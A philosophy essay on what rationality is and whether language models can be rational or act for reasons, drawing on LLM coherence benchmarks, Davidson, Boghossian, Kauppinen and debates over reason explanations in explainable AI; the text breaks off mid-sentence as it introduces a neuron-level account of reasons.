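*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) evaluates about twenty models released from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the University of Chicago, gave the models questionnaires, reasoning problems and games designed for people, covering six domains from psychology to group decisions. They scored each answer between 0 and 1 and compared the results with published figures for humans. They also ran a few models built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, on the tests from cognitive science.

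On those tests, people averaged 0.58, GPT-4o 0.68, o1 0.77 and DeepSeek V3 0.79. One of the tests was an abstract version of the Wason selection task, in which the participant chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. People scored 0.19, GPT-4o 0.33 and o1 a perfect 1.00. But o1 and DeepSeek V3 both scored zero on a test of the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, where people scored 0.59. Most models also did worse than people in the strategic games. Models may have seen some of these problems in training, so the researchers altered names and numbers in three of the tests, but most scores barely changed.

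The total scores are weak evidence of conformity to logical norms, because the benchmark also measures many other things. It does include some coherence requirements, such as not judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. But it also awards points for avoiding risk, even though a person can seek out risks without breaking any rule of logic. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does, the "rational" score is how often the model betrays its partner.

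*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) reports a narrower test of seven much newer models. Potash asked the models for probabilities that should be consistent with one another and checked whether they were. Suppose a news source is either careful or careless, and a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to its being careful, based on its record. The model also assigns a certain report a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. To be consistent, it must assign the report an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to match another.

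GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. On average, their direct answers were 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points away from what their other answers implied. The gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, were several times as large on the log-odds scale that Potash used for the main comparison. Every model was nearly perfect on artificial problems that stated all the numbers. The large gaps appeared mainly when a model had to both turn words such as "usually" into numbers and work through a claim with several linked parts.

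Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, which bears on Keeling and Street's worry. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so much of its incoherence was instability. Gemini's gaps kept much of their size and direction across wordings, which looks more like a stable inconsistency. The effect of wording can therefore be separated from incoherence, at least statistically. But the models reasoned before they answered, and they may have worked out each number afresh instead of reporting a credence they already had, so even consistent answers would not show that they had prior credences.

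Other recent results also suggest that models are roughly but seldom exactly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' measured beliefs were rarely exactly coherent, but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. Filbry and colleagues found that, when revising probabilities without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. With modern reasoning and the ability to run code, they did drastically better. Hofweber and colleagues had argued that norms of updating don't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. The experimental results that Filbry and colleagues put into the conversation are a natural candidate, although a critic could say that they are evidence only for the people reading them.

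*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models that had learned only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following Bayes' rule. On Hofweber and colleagues' argument, such models have no beliefs, and the norms of rationality do not apply to them. If both claims are right, a system can come closer to conforming to those norms while remaining arational, which makes it harder to infer rationality from coherent behaviour.

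The tests also leave unclear whose credences they measure. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes a test based on Dutch books, recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and checking for coherence only within that role. This is a sensible method, since a model playing an optimist has no obvious reason to agree with the same model playing a pessimist. But coherence requirements apply to the attitudes of a single thinker. If a model has a different set of "credences" for every role, anyone who calls it coherent has to say which set belongs to the model.

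### Coherent beliefs without evidence

Suppose a man named Victor is certain, without any evidence, that pigeons are surveillance drones. He believes everything that plainly follows from this, including that pigeons need charging and that people who claim to have dissected one are lying. His credences obey the axioms of probability, and he takes the means he thinks necessary to his ends, such as keeping the curtains closed. He meets every requirement on the list, but is he rational?

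Most people would say that he isn't. An objectivist could respond by requiring Victor to update his credences by Bayes' rule, but the rule only tells him how to get from old credences to new ones, not where to start. If he starts out certain that pigeons are drones, no evidence to which he gave a nonzero probability beforehand will make him less certain. The objectivist could also require him to believe only what he thinks his evidence supports. But Victor could be wrong about that too, and think that a pigeon's blank stare is excellent evidence that it is a drone.

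The objectivist could instead accept the result and call Victor badly mistaken, or unreasonable, but not irrational. This is consistent and keeps the account simple, but "rational" then no longer covers much of what we want from a thinker. Potash's results show the same gap. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 0.08 on the log-odds scale from what its other answers implied, but by 0.34 from the correct probabilities. Coherence was still informative, since the answers that fitted together worst tended to be the least accurate. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

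A third option is to add a separate norm that beliefs should respond to the evidence. Some philosophers, including Alex Worsnip, accept both coherence and responsiveness to reasons as parts of rationality. An objectivist who does this gives up the claim that rationality consists only in coherence.

### Why be coherent at all?

A norm can apply to someone without having any authority over them. Leffler illustrates this with Philippa Foot's view of etiquette, on which its rules apply to you whether or not you care about them, but you need not follow them unless something else, such as a reason, requires you to. The requirements of coherence may also apply to us without having authority over us. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny denies that they have normative force of their own, and John Broome treats it as an open question whether we have reason to meet them.

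If the narrow-scope requirement gave people reasons, a man planning to poison his neighbour would acquire a reason to buy arsenic just by planning the murder. On the wide-scope reading, he has a reason only to make his attitudes coherent. Even this is odd, because the neighbour lives as long as the man fails to take the means to his end, and it is unclear why it would be any better for him to be coherent.

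Kolodny offers an explanation of why coherence seems to matter. Someone who believes they have conclusive reason to do something will feel that they ought to do it, because that is how things look from their own standpoint. That feeling comes from the reasons they think they have, not from a further rule requiring coherence.

One reply in defense of coherence, suggested by Joyce's argument about accuracy, is that incoherent credences are always further from the truth than they need to be. But this makes coherence valuable as a means to accuracy, and it isn't always the most important means. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.1. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain are coherent, and their average Brier score is 0.68. Credences of 0.2 and 0.9 are incoherent, but their average score is 0.19, which is lower and so much more accurate. Someone who cares about the truth would therefore do well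 to check the forecast before checking whether their credences are coherent. The argument also doesn't apply to intentions, so it can't show why the means we intend should fit our ends.

Constitutivists, who explain norms by what it takes to be an agent, give a different reply. Broome mentions, without endorsing, the idea that a creature that wasn't rational at all might not be an agent, and that creatures like us might be unable to help treating rationality as binding. This is partly right, since someone who never took any means to any end would hardly be acting. But the shmagency objection applies here too. Agents may be unable to escape agency, because trying to escape is itself something an agent does, but Leffler replies that a shmagent may never have been an agent and so has nothing to escape from. Constitutivism also doesn't explain why an ordinary person, who is an agent despite a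 few contradictions, should get rid of them.

Kiesewetter, Joseph Raz and others deny that there are independent requirements of coherence. They think incoherence matters because it is a sign that someone has made a mistake about their reasons. If you believe both p and not-p, your evidence can't adequately support both beliefs, so you hold at least one of them without good enough reason. This explains why contradictions are worth avoiding without treating coherence as valuable for its own sake. It also gives the expected verdict on Victor, whose beliefs about pigeons fit together perfectly but have nothing to support them. However, this account differs from the objectivist one because it makes rationality depend on reasons.

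## Rationality as responding to one's own reasons

The woman with the umbrella did nothing irrational, even though no rain was coming. So if rationality means responding to reasons, those reasons can't simply be the facts. On the subjectivist account, they are the reasons she has from her own standpoint.

*Things That Make Things Reasonable* (Gibbons 2010) uses two cases to argue that reasons themselves depend on perspective, whereas many philosophers accept only that rationality does. In the first, you check at night that you have milk for breakfast, but a thief takes it while you sleep and leaves no trace. Going out to buy milk the next morning, before you open the fridge, would be unreasonable, even though you happen to need some. In the second, you know you have run out, but someone secretly leaves a carton in your fridge. Going to the shop is then perfectly reasonable, even though you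 don't need to.

### Anna, Beate and Cecile

Kauppinen, in *Rationality as the Rule of Reason*, starts from three people, two of whom he adapts from Derek Parfit.

- Anna can have an operation today, with five minutes of mild pain, or tomorrow, with seven. She believes that she has most reason to choose today, but she forms the intention to have it tomorrow.
- Beate intends to buy new shoes today and believes that she must leave right now to do so. She doesn't intend to leave.
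- Cecile can have five minutes of mild pain today or an hour of agony tomorrow. Tomorrow is Tuesday, and she believes that she has no reason to avoid pain on future Tuesdays. She intends to have the operation tomorrow.

Anna goes against her own view of her reasons. Beate breaks the means-end requirement, which we can see without knowing what she thinks about reasons. Cecile, like Victor with his pigeons, is coherent and does what she thinks she ought to do. Her mistake is not recognising an hour of agony as a reason to choose the other operation. Kauppinen agrees with Parfit that her choice is much more foolish than Anna's, so a theory on which only Anna is at fault is incomplete.

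### Living up to one's own view

T. M. Scanlon and Niko Kolodny build their accounts on cases like Anna's. Roughly, they think people are irrational when they lack an attitude they judge they have conclusive reason to have. This explains why calling someone irrational is a criticism of that person, unlike complaining that a machine is faulty. If neurons misfired at random and gave Beate the intention to leave, her attitudes would fit together, but she would deserve no credit for it. Kauppinen compares her to a ballerina whose graceful movements come from stumbling on a drug.

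John Broome objects that this standard is too weak. A woman might intend an end and believe that a certain means is necessary, but not believe that her reasons require her to intend the means. If she doesn't intend it, she has done nothing wrong by her own standards, yet she is obviously irrational. On this standard, a thinker who rejected every rule could never break one. Broome also points out that people rarely have beliefs about their reasons.

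Kauppinen replies that anyone who has intentions already holds some views about reasons. Suppose you know that there is ice cream in the freezer and you are wondering whether to have any. Once you decide to, the fact that you must open the freezer to get it becomes a reason to open it. You don't need to think this in words. But if somebody tells you to leave the freezer shut, you will say that you can't get the ice cream without opening it. If a friend says he is getting ice cream but doesn't move towards the freezer, you will doubt that he means it. So if Beate really intends to buy shoes, she already treats the need to leave as a reason to leave, and she is at odds with herself just as Anna is. On this view, a being that treated nothing as a reason would have no intentions, so it could not be an agent who had rejected the rules.

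This is a good reply about means and ends, but it doesn't help with Cecile, who has intentions and still dismisses Tuesdays. Kauppinen therefore adds that a person's view of their reasons must be *competent*, that is, come from a disposition that tends to pick out real reasons. Cecile's view doesn't, so the addition gives the right verdict, but it also makes the account less subjectivist, because what counts as competent depends on what reasons there really are.

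Another problem with Kolodny's version is that calling Anna irrational only points out what she already thinks she has reason to do. People who call someone irrational often mean more than this, and sometimes mean that the person's own standards are wrong. Way argues in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* that it is a mistake to assume that accounts based on subjective reasons have the same limitation.

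### Beliefs, evidence and facts

Parfit's version requires people to respond to apparent reasons, which depend on their beliefs about the situation and not on their opinions about reasons. Cecile believes that tomorrow's operation will be agony. That would be a reason to avoid it whatever she thinks about Tuesdays, so Parfit can call her irrational.

But beliefs can be unreasonable. *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) adapts an example from Bernard Williams in which someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that a glass of petrol is one. In one version, the petrol looks and smells like gin, and a barman has served it in response to an order. In the other, it looks and smells like petrol and is in a mechanic's garage. What the person has reason to do depends on which information we count.

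| Reasons relative to | Petrol disguised as gin | Obvious petrol |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| The person's evidence | Drink | Don't drink |
| The person's beliefs | Drink | Drink |

Someone who drinks at the bar is unlucky, but drinking in the garage is irrational. Only the evidence row matches both verdicts. Apparent reasons, as defined here, belong in the bottom row, so responding to them can't be all that rationality requires.

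Whiting (2014), in *Keep Things in Perspective*, raises a different problem, which remains even if we count only rational beliefs. Mary has good grounds for believing that Peter is Superman. She also believes that only Superman can save the world, that kryptonite is fatal to him, and that Peter is wearing a kryptonite necklace. It is rational for her to take the necklace off him. But Peter is not Superman, and two different people could not have been one person, so Mary's beliefs could not all be true. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, "if A were true, B would be true" is true whatever B is when A is impossible. So the formula gives Mary an apparent reason to remove the necklace and another to leave it on.

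Whiting argues that the formula fails because it makes rationality depend on what is possible, which can lie entirely outside a person's perspective. He proposes instead that someone has a subjective reason to act if it is knowable *a priori* (by thinking alone) that the facts would give them a reason to do so if things are as they appear. Mary can work out that, if things are as they seem, she should remove the necklace, but not that she should leave it on.

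What people can work out also depends on their abilities. In another of Whiting's examples, Will gets a billion dollars if he types the trillionth prime number into a computer, but typing any other number destroys the world. Will can't calculate the number, and Whiting thinks it is not even slightly rational for him to type it. Wodak reports Errol Lord's objection that the proposal seems to require everyone with subjective reasons to have the concept of a reason. Whiting anticipates this worry and suggests that people might express a judgment about their reasons simply by acting in response to how things appear.

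### Evidence and possession

Some philosophers want to show that rational people respond to real reasons even when they are deceived. Their general strategy, as Littlejohn describes it in *Being More Realistic About Reasons*, is to limit normative reasons to those that meet some condition on what the agent knows or could know. Kiesewetter ties rationality to the available evidence, while Lord ties it to the reasons a person *possesses*, which must be facts they are in a position to know.

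The drinker at the bar can have a reason to drink even though "this is gin" is false. As González de Prado Salas (2018) explains in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts*, the glass *appears* to contain gin, and that fact can count in favour of drinking.

Kiesewetter thinks that the appearance of gin favours drinking as strongly as real gin would. Lord thinks it favours drinking less strongly, but adds that the reasons against drinking are usually weaker too when someone is deceived, so the balance stays the same. González de Prado Salas replies that deception can weaken the reasons on only one side. Suppose the drink only looks like gin, but the drinker correctly hears a friend say that the drinks are overpriced. Only the reason for drinking is weakened, so Lord's account might imply that the drinker is irrational, even though everything seems to him just as it would if the gin were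 real.

Lord adds a second condition on possessing a reason because of a case derived from Broome. A waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella. A renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless, so she eats the fish. She knows a fact that is an excellent reason to leave it, but she doesn't seem irrational. Lord says she doesn't possess this reason because she doesn't know how to use it. To know how, she would have to be disposed to leave the fish when such a fact is a reason to leave it.

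Fogal and Worsnip respond with the case of Lewis, who also eats fish that he knows to contain salmonella. He thinks bacteria are harmless because they are "natural", although spoiled food has made him ill before and he knows that scientists disagree with him. He isn't disposed to leave the fish uneaten either, so Lord's condition excuses him along with Lois. This makes it harder to call people irrational the less sensitive they are to their evidence. Lord replies that someone with no such disposition at all would be very odd. Fogal and Worsnip think it is easy enough to imagine a conspiracy theorist who treats whatever scientists say as evidence for the opposite.

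They suggest that the mistake is to treat "the fish contains salmonella" as a reason by itself. It supports leaving the fish only together with other facts, such as that salmonella is harmful. Lois has been misled about whether salmonella is harmful, but Lewis has plenty of evidence that it is. This seems right to me, although they admit there may be no simple rule about how many of these facts a person must be in a position to know.

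### Two kinds of rationality

Kiesewetter and Lord think that incoherence is always a sign that some attitude lacks adequate support. Fogal and Worsnip doubt this, and they argue that even if it were true, it wouldn't be enough to explain what is wrong with incoherence. For example, Tom believes, against all his evidence, that he is Superman, and he believes that Superman can fly. After several failed attempts, he also believes that he himself cannot fly. This last belief is well supported, but it makes his beliefs contradict each other, which is a second fault. His brother Tim has the same delusion and thinks that he *can* fly. Tim has more unsupported beliefs than Tom, but he is more coherent.

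Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality. *Substantive* rationality is being reasonable in light of one's evidence, and *structural* rationality is coherence. If only the substantive kind existed, Tim would simply be less rational than Tom. Fogal and Worsnip deny that structural rationality is a response to reasons. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea is incoherent, but none of these preferences is a belief that could supply a reason against the others.

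If they are right, neither the objectivist nor the subjectivist account covers everything we call rationality. The subjectivist account is best understood as a theory of substantive rationality in which reasons are relative to evidence.

### What kind of perspective does this require?

Every version of the account requires a standpoint, which rules out the smoke detector. Some reasons also require the agent to distinguish itself from other things. The man watching a burning coat on a security monitor has an apparent reason to take off his own coat only if he realises that the burning coat is his. But distinguishing oneself from other things doesn't always require a thought containing "I". A dog that walks round a puddle treats the puddle as being in *its* way. Many reasons for belief don't involve the thinker, as when someone infers from a car in the drive that a friend is at home.

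It is less clear whether the account requires felt experience. A zombie version of Anna, which functions exactly as she does but feels nothing, would also tell the surgeon that today's operation makes more sense and then book tomorrow's. Kauppinen explains taking something as a reason in terms of what a person is disposed to do, which can be as little as being willing to cite it when challenged or being puzzled by people who ignore it. The zombie has these dispositions too, unless puzzlement has to feel like something, so on this version of the account it is as irrational as Anna. Gibbons's idea of a perspective gives a similar result, because it includes what people believe, know, are in a position to know or are justified in believing, and he doesn't add that any of this must be felt.

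An hour of "agony" would not hurt a zombie version of Cecile. If the zombie can believe that agony is coming, its belief is false, and the pain gives it no normative reason to choose today, though it could still have an apparent reason to do so.

Felt experience could matter more on the evidence-based version. Fogal and Worsnip's drinker in the garage *smells* petrol. Whiting includes perceptual experience in a person's perspective, and also feelings, since a fear of dogs can make a dog look dangerous. If evidence consists of felt experience, a zombie in the garage has no evidence that the glass contains petrol. But its nose detects the petrol, and it can use that information to decide whether to drink. Anyone who thinks this isn't enough needs a separate argument about consciousness and justified belief to show what the feeling adds.

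In a familiar thought experiment, Norma lives a normal life. Enya has exactly the same experiences, but an evil demon produces them, and many of her beliefs are false. Most philosophers think the two are equally rational, which suggests that rationality depends on how things seem from the inside. This doesn't settle whether a zombie, which shares their functioning but not their experiences, would be equally rational. Norma and Enya share both, so comparing them can't show whether rationality depends on experience or on functioning.

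### A language model's standpoint

Suppose a user gives a language model a notice saying that a bridge is closed and asks for a route, and the model recommends a detour. If the bridge has since reopened but nothing in the conversation indicates this, the detour is still sensible given the information the model had, like drinking at the bar. If the next line of the notice says that the bridge reopened in May, recommending the detour is more like drinking in the garage, because the model had the information that the bridge was open.

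Being able to judge an answer relative to information doesn't show that the system producing it has a standpoint, since we could judge a satnav in the same way. A language model does more than a satnav, because it can cite the closure when the user questions the route and object to another route that ignores it. These are some of the dispositions that Kauppinen describes, but they are meant to show that the model endorses an influence that the closure really had. A model could defend the detour fluently after choosing it for some other reason, and only experiments can show how often that happens. The defence would also be weak evidence of endorsement if the model dropped it at the first sign of disagreement.

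If the account doesn't require felt experience, it leaves open whether a language model can be rational in this sense. That depends on whether the model has something close enough to beliefs, and on whether it treats considerations as reasons or only produces text in which someone does.

### One standpoint or many?

Tom's beliefs are incoherent because Tom holds all of them. So before we can call a language model incoherent, we have to know which of its answers belong to the same standpoint.

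Thousands of people may be using one model at the same time. One user says her meeting is on Tuesday, and a colleague of hers says the same meeting is on Thursday. The model plans each person's week accordingly. This is no more incoherent than two assistants each believing their own employer, because the two pieces of information never appear in the same conversation.

The trained network together with the text of one conversation is a better candidate for the model's standpoint than the network alone, since a fact that the user mentions early on can change later advice. The network's billions of numbers are the same in both conversations, which explains why the model gives both users similar answers about the capital of Australia. But the network alone contains no information about either meeting, and it judges nothing until it has some text to work on. A standpoint that includes the conversation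 may last only a few minutes, but the subjectivist account doesn't require it to last longer. A person with severe amnesia can still respond sensibly to what they know now. If the software saves notes from one conversation and supplies them in the next, the standpoint extends across both.

This affects how we should interpret tests of coherence. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation. If each conversation has its own standpoint, the gaps he found show that the network answers inconsistently across conversations, not that there is a conflict within a single standpoint. That is still a defect, but a different one from Tom's.

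The question is harder when a model plays a character. Suppose a user asks the model to play a sea captain who believes that the earth is flat, and the captain refuses to sail west in case he falls off the edge. His refusal is rational given his beliefs. An actor playing the captain would also have his own standpoint, and the actor's reason for refusing would be that the part calls for it. Does the model have anything like the actor's separate standpoint?

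We can test whether a conversation's standpoint is wider than that of the character a model is playing by checking whether information from outside the role still affects what the model writes. Suppose the model is playing a captain, and the user interrupts the scene to mention a real pain in his chest. If the model drops the captain's voice and tells him to call an ambulance, the conversation's standpoint is wider than the captain's. If it stays in character and treats the pain as part of the story, there is less reason to think so. Even the first result would not show that there is a single self behind all the roles, because the helpful assistant who takes over may be another character that developers trained the model to play by default.

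This is compatible with an account based on apparent reasons, which requires only that some body of information and attitudes guides the answer. It is a bigger problem for Kauppinen, who thinks that a charge of irrationality criticizes a person directly and the person's attitudes only indirectly. If a model's answer is unreasonable, he would have to say whether the criticism applies to the captain, the assistant or the system that produces both.

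## Doing something for a reason, and not just in line with it

A system can give exactly the answer the evidence supports without responding to the evidence. Imagine a machine that contains only a very long table. Each row lists a set of premises and a conclusion that validly follows from them. If someone types "If it's raining, the match is off" and "It's raining", the machine finds the row with those sentences and prints "The match is off". It never makes a logical mistake as long as the premises are in the table.

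The machine conforms to the rules of logic, but the rules don't guide it. If a clerk had mistakenly typed "The match is on" into that row, the machine would have printed that instead. The rules did guide whoever filled in the table correctly, so some reasoning took place, but only before anyone switched the machine on.

Block imagined a machine that could hold a whole conversation by looking up its replies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a system that doesn't look up its answers can still conform to reasons without being guided by them. A pocket calculator gives the right answer to sums that nobody stored in it, and few people think it has reasons for its answers.

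### Davidson's climber

The same gap exists in people. Tariq visits his aunt every Sunday. He enjoys her company, and he also believes that the visits will keep him in her will. Both considerations favour going, and he is aware of both, but that doesn't determine which one is his reason for going.

Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that a person acts for a reason when a desire or similar attitude, together with a belief that the action would satisfy it, causes the action. If the thought of the will doesn't help cause Tariq to get on the bus, the inheritance isn't his reason, even though he could cite it. On this account, the lookup table never does anything for a reason, because it has no desires or beliefs that could cause what it does.

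Davidson himself identified the main difficulty in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go for a reason, because he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson concluded that the reason has to cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what the right way was.

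Beliefs can have deviant causes too. Suppose a patient reads a test result that makes a serious illness very likely. The result terrifies him, and the terror convinces him that he is ill. A result that made the illness unlikely would have convinced him just as much. The actual result supports his belief and caused it, but he doesn't hold the belief on the basis of that support.

One response is that acting for a reason requires an intention, and the climber never formed an intention to let go. This deals with the original case, but not with a version in which he does form the intention and forming it makes his hands shake. A better response is that when someone acts for a reason, the details of what they do depend on the details of the reason. If the climber had let go for a reason, he would have opened whichever hand held the rope, and tried again if the rope caught on his glove. When his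 hands tremble, his fingers slip in the same way whether or not that helps him drop his companion.

This kind of sensitivity is probably necessary for acting on a reason, but it doesn't seem sufficient. A good thermostat adjusts the heating to small changes in temperature, but few people would say it turns the boiler on *for the reason* that the room is cold.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

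Paul Boghossian thinks that reasoning, at least, also requires an attitude towards the reason. In "What Is Inference?" (2014), he describes a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The person hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian proposes that someone who infers a conclusion takes the premises to support it, and draws it because of that. He calls this the *taking condition*. The depressive, the frightened patient and the lookup table don't meet it.

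What is it to take premises to support a conclusion? The obvious answer is that it is a belief, but this runs into a problem that Lewis Carroll described in a short dialogue of 1895 between Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose you accept two premises:

- A: If it's raining, the match is off.
- B: It's raining.

Suppose you want to conclude Z, that the match is off, from premises A and B. According to the taking condition, you must take A and B to support Z. If this taking is a belief, its content is something like C, that if A and B are true, then Z is true. But if you need C to reach Z, then C appears to be a further premise. You must now take A, B and C together to support Z, which requires another belief, D, and so on forever. In Carroll's version of this regress, the tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles writes down but never accepts Z.

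The usual lesson is that a rule of inference can't be just another premise. Perhaps taking the premises to support the conclusion means *following* a rule. But if following a rule involves having it in mind and working out how it applies to the present case, the regress returns, because working this out is itself an inference. Boghossian recognises this and has suggested that we may have to accept rule-following as something we cannot analyse. That would stop the regress, but also make it very hard to tell whether a dog or a computer program follows rules.

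Other philosophers weaken the condition. For John Broome, following a rule is, roughly, being disposed to move from certain kinds of premises to a certain kind of conclusion, where the move seems right to the reasoner. Its seeming right involves being open to correcting it. Kauppinen similarly holds that treating something as a reason includes being willing to cite it when challenged. Because dispositions aren't further premises, these accounts avoid a regress.

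Boghossian objects that the depressive also has a disposition to go from one thought to another, in this case from the thought that they are having fun to thoughts about suffering. Another worry is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one when tired is still trying to add, and we can't tell which answers are errors just from a list of what they are disposed to write down. Openness to correction helps with both problems. The tired adder will change the answer on checking it, whereas the depressive won't stop thinking about suffering when someone points out that it doesn't follow from their having fun.

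A very large lookup table could also imitate corrections, if its rows included every likely challenge and a suitable reply. So observing that a system gives an answer and later defends or withdraws it isn't enough to show that it answered for a reason. How the system is organised inside also matters. When somebody objects to a person's conclusion, the person reconsiders the thought that led to it, whereas the table's reply comes from a row with no connection to the one that produced its answer.

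### The dog at the crossroads

According to an ancient story about the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog follows its quarry to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs the first path and the second, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Chrysippus apparently thought that the dog had in effect reasoned that the quarry took one of the three paths, that it didn't take the first or the second, and that it therefore took the third. A sceptic will reply that failing twice to find a scent may simply make the dog run faster.

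On Davidson's causal account, the dog seems to act for a reason. It wants to catch its prey and believes that the prey went down the third path, and these states cause it to run there. Davidson would have disagreed, because he came to think that a creature without language has no beliefs, but someone can accept the causal account without accepting that view.

If taking is a belief *about support*, the dog almost certainly fails the taking condition. It would need to think about how finding no scent bears on where to run next, and hardly anyone believes dogs can do that. Defenders of the condition can say that the dog acts intelligently but does something less than inferring.

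A dog runs to the door when its owner reaches for the lead. On a dispositional account, whether it does so for a reason depends on what else it does. If it also runs when the owner is only putting the lead away in a drawer, the lead may be no more than a trigger. If it soon learns that a lead and slippers mean no walk, and stops halfway down the hall when it notices the slippers, it is responding to something closer to the reason for going to the door, which is that a walk is coming. On this account, acting for reasons comes in degrees, and a dog does it within a narrow range. A dog cannot cite the lead when challenged, so an account that requires agents to cite their reasons will exclude dogs as well as infants.

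None of these accounts mentions felt experience, though some philosophers think that guidance depends on it.

### Does a hiring program have reasons?

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued in 2022 that we can explain the outputs of AI systems by citing the systems' reasons. In their main example, a manager named Herbert makes the final decision about job applicants with the help of a program that ranks them. Herbert thinks that April, who is Black, is one of the best three candidates, but the program leaves her out of its top three. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

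1. Herbert is responsible for discriminating against April only if he is in a position to know that rejecting her would be discriminatory.
2. When he and the program disagree, a good way for him to find out is to compare its reasons with his own.
3. A motivating reason, in a functional sense, is information that plays a certain role in determining an output. The system need not be aware of it.
4. Some of the information in the program plays this role.
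5. So explanations that cite the program's reasons can be correct, and they would help Herbert to decide responsibly.

The program might have found that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert knew this, he could weigh it against what he likes about her. If he learned instead that her postcode and hobbies had counted heavily, he might suspect that they were proxies for her race.

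The first two premises show at most that it would be *useful* for the program to have reasons that Herbert could examine. Whether it has any depends on the third and fourth. The third is too permissive unless we say more about the "certain role", because the premises that someone types into the lookup table also determine its output. Baum and colleagues want an explanation to cite the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and they rule out confabulation. But since many systems are too complicated to follow, they suggest building a simpler model that gives similar answers for similar applicants, and attributing reasons to that model. This is in tension with their requirement, because the simpler model can agree with the original program about every applicant who resembles April and still reach its answers differently, so it may not show what contributed to the program's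 recommendation.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the related claim that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. The rest of the argument could follow the 2022 one. A hiring program that works well recommends people whom the facts favour, and it does so across too wide a range of cases for this to be luck. So it responds to facts that are normative reasons, and we can explain its recommendations by citing those facts.

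But a smoke detector also works well in a wide range of fires, and not by luck. It works because engineers designed it to go off when there is smoke. Similarly, a hiring program works because developers adjusted it until its rankings were good. Either explanation could be true of a device that acts for no reasons, so the argument needs a premise about *how* the system succeeds.

Schmidt seems to have a fairly undemanding notion of reasons. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt*, Schmidt and Steffen discuss the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that human action involves *two-way powers*, which a person can either exercise or not at a given moment. Someone at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or leave it there, but a fragile glass breaks when something hits it hard enough. Schmidt says that current AI systems plausibly lack two-way powers. If acting for a reason requires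 such powers, she should deny that those systems act for reasons.

### Graff's reply

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken. His target is the claim that methods for explaining *black-box models*, whose inner workings people cannot follow, reveal the models' reasons. His argument has this structure:

1. There are two main families of views about what a reason explanation is. Views in one family appeal to causes or dispositions, and views in the other appeal to interpretation.
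2. On a causal or dispositional view, an agent with a motivating reason has a normative attitude, and its causal or dispositional states must ground that attitude. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do this.
3. On an interpretative view, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker accurately, and must assume that it has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.
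4. So these methods don't provide reason explanations on either kind of view.

A normative why-question is about why something counted in favour of the decision. If April's tendency to change jobs counted against her, the question is why that is bad in a manager. Herbert could say that replacing managers is expensive and that he wants the company to do well. The program doesn't seem to have an answer. The company's concerns explain why someone built it to penalise people who leave early, but they are not the program's own concerns. Graff thinks that causal explanations would describe such programs better, and that talk of their reasons may lead users to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

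The argument is persuasive about a program that only ranks applicants. It is less decisive in general, because its second premise is only that it is *unclear* how a model's states could ground a normative attitude. Someone who explains such attitudes in terms of dispositions to cite, weigh and reconsider reasons could reply that it is clear enough what a system would have to do to have one. A ranking program does none of these things, but a language model can defend and revise its answers, as when a user questions the detour it suggested around a closed bridge. Graff can still ask whether the defence is *accurate*, and whether it expresses the concerns of the model or only those of a character it is playing.

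Some people defend reason explanations for AI by pointing out that human decisions are opaque too. They argue that we accept "she had more experience" as an explanation of a manager's decision, though nobody can trace every event in the manager's brain, so a simplified explanation should be good enough for a machine. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. Even if they were, the defence would not answer Graff, because an explanation that simplifies someone's reasons is acceptable only if the person has reasons.

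### Reasons as vectors

Two recent proposals give "reason" a mathematical definition that researchers can apply to real systems. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply it to single neurons. A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that produces a number, its *activation*, for each input. They treat a neuron as a reason that speaks for or against claims about the input, such as "this image shows a 3". The method has four steps:

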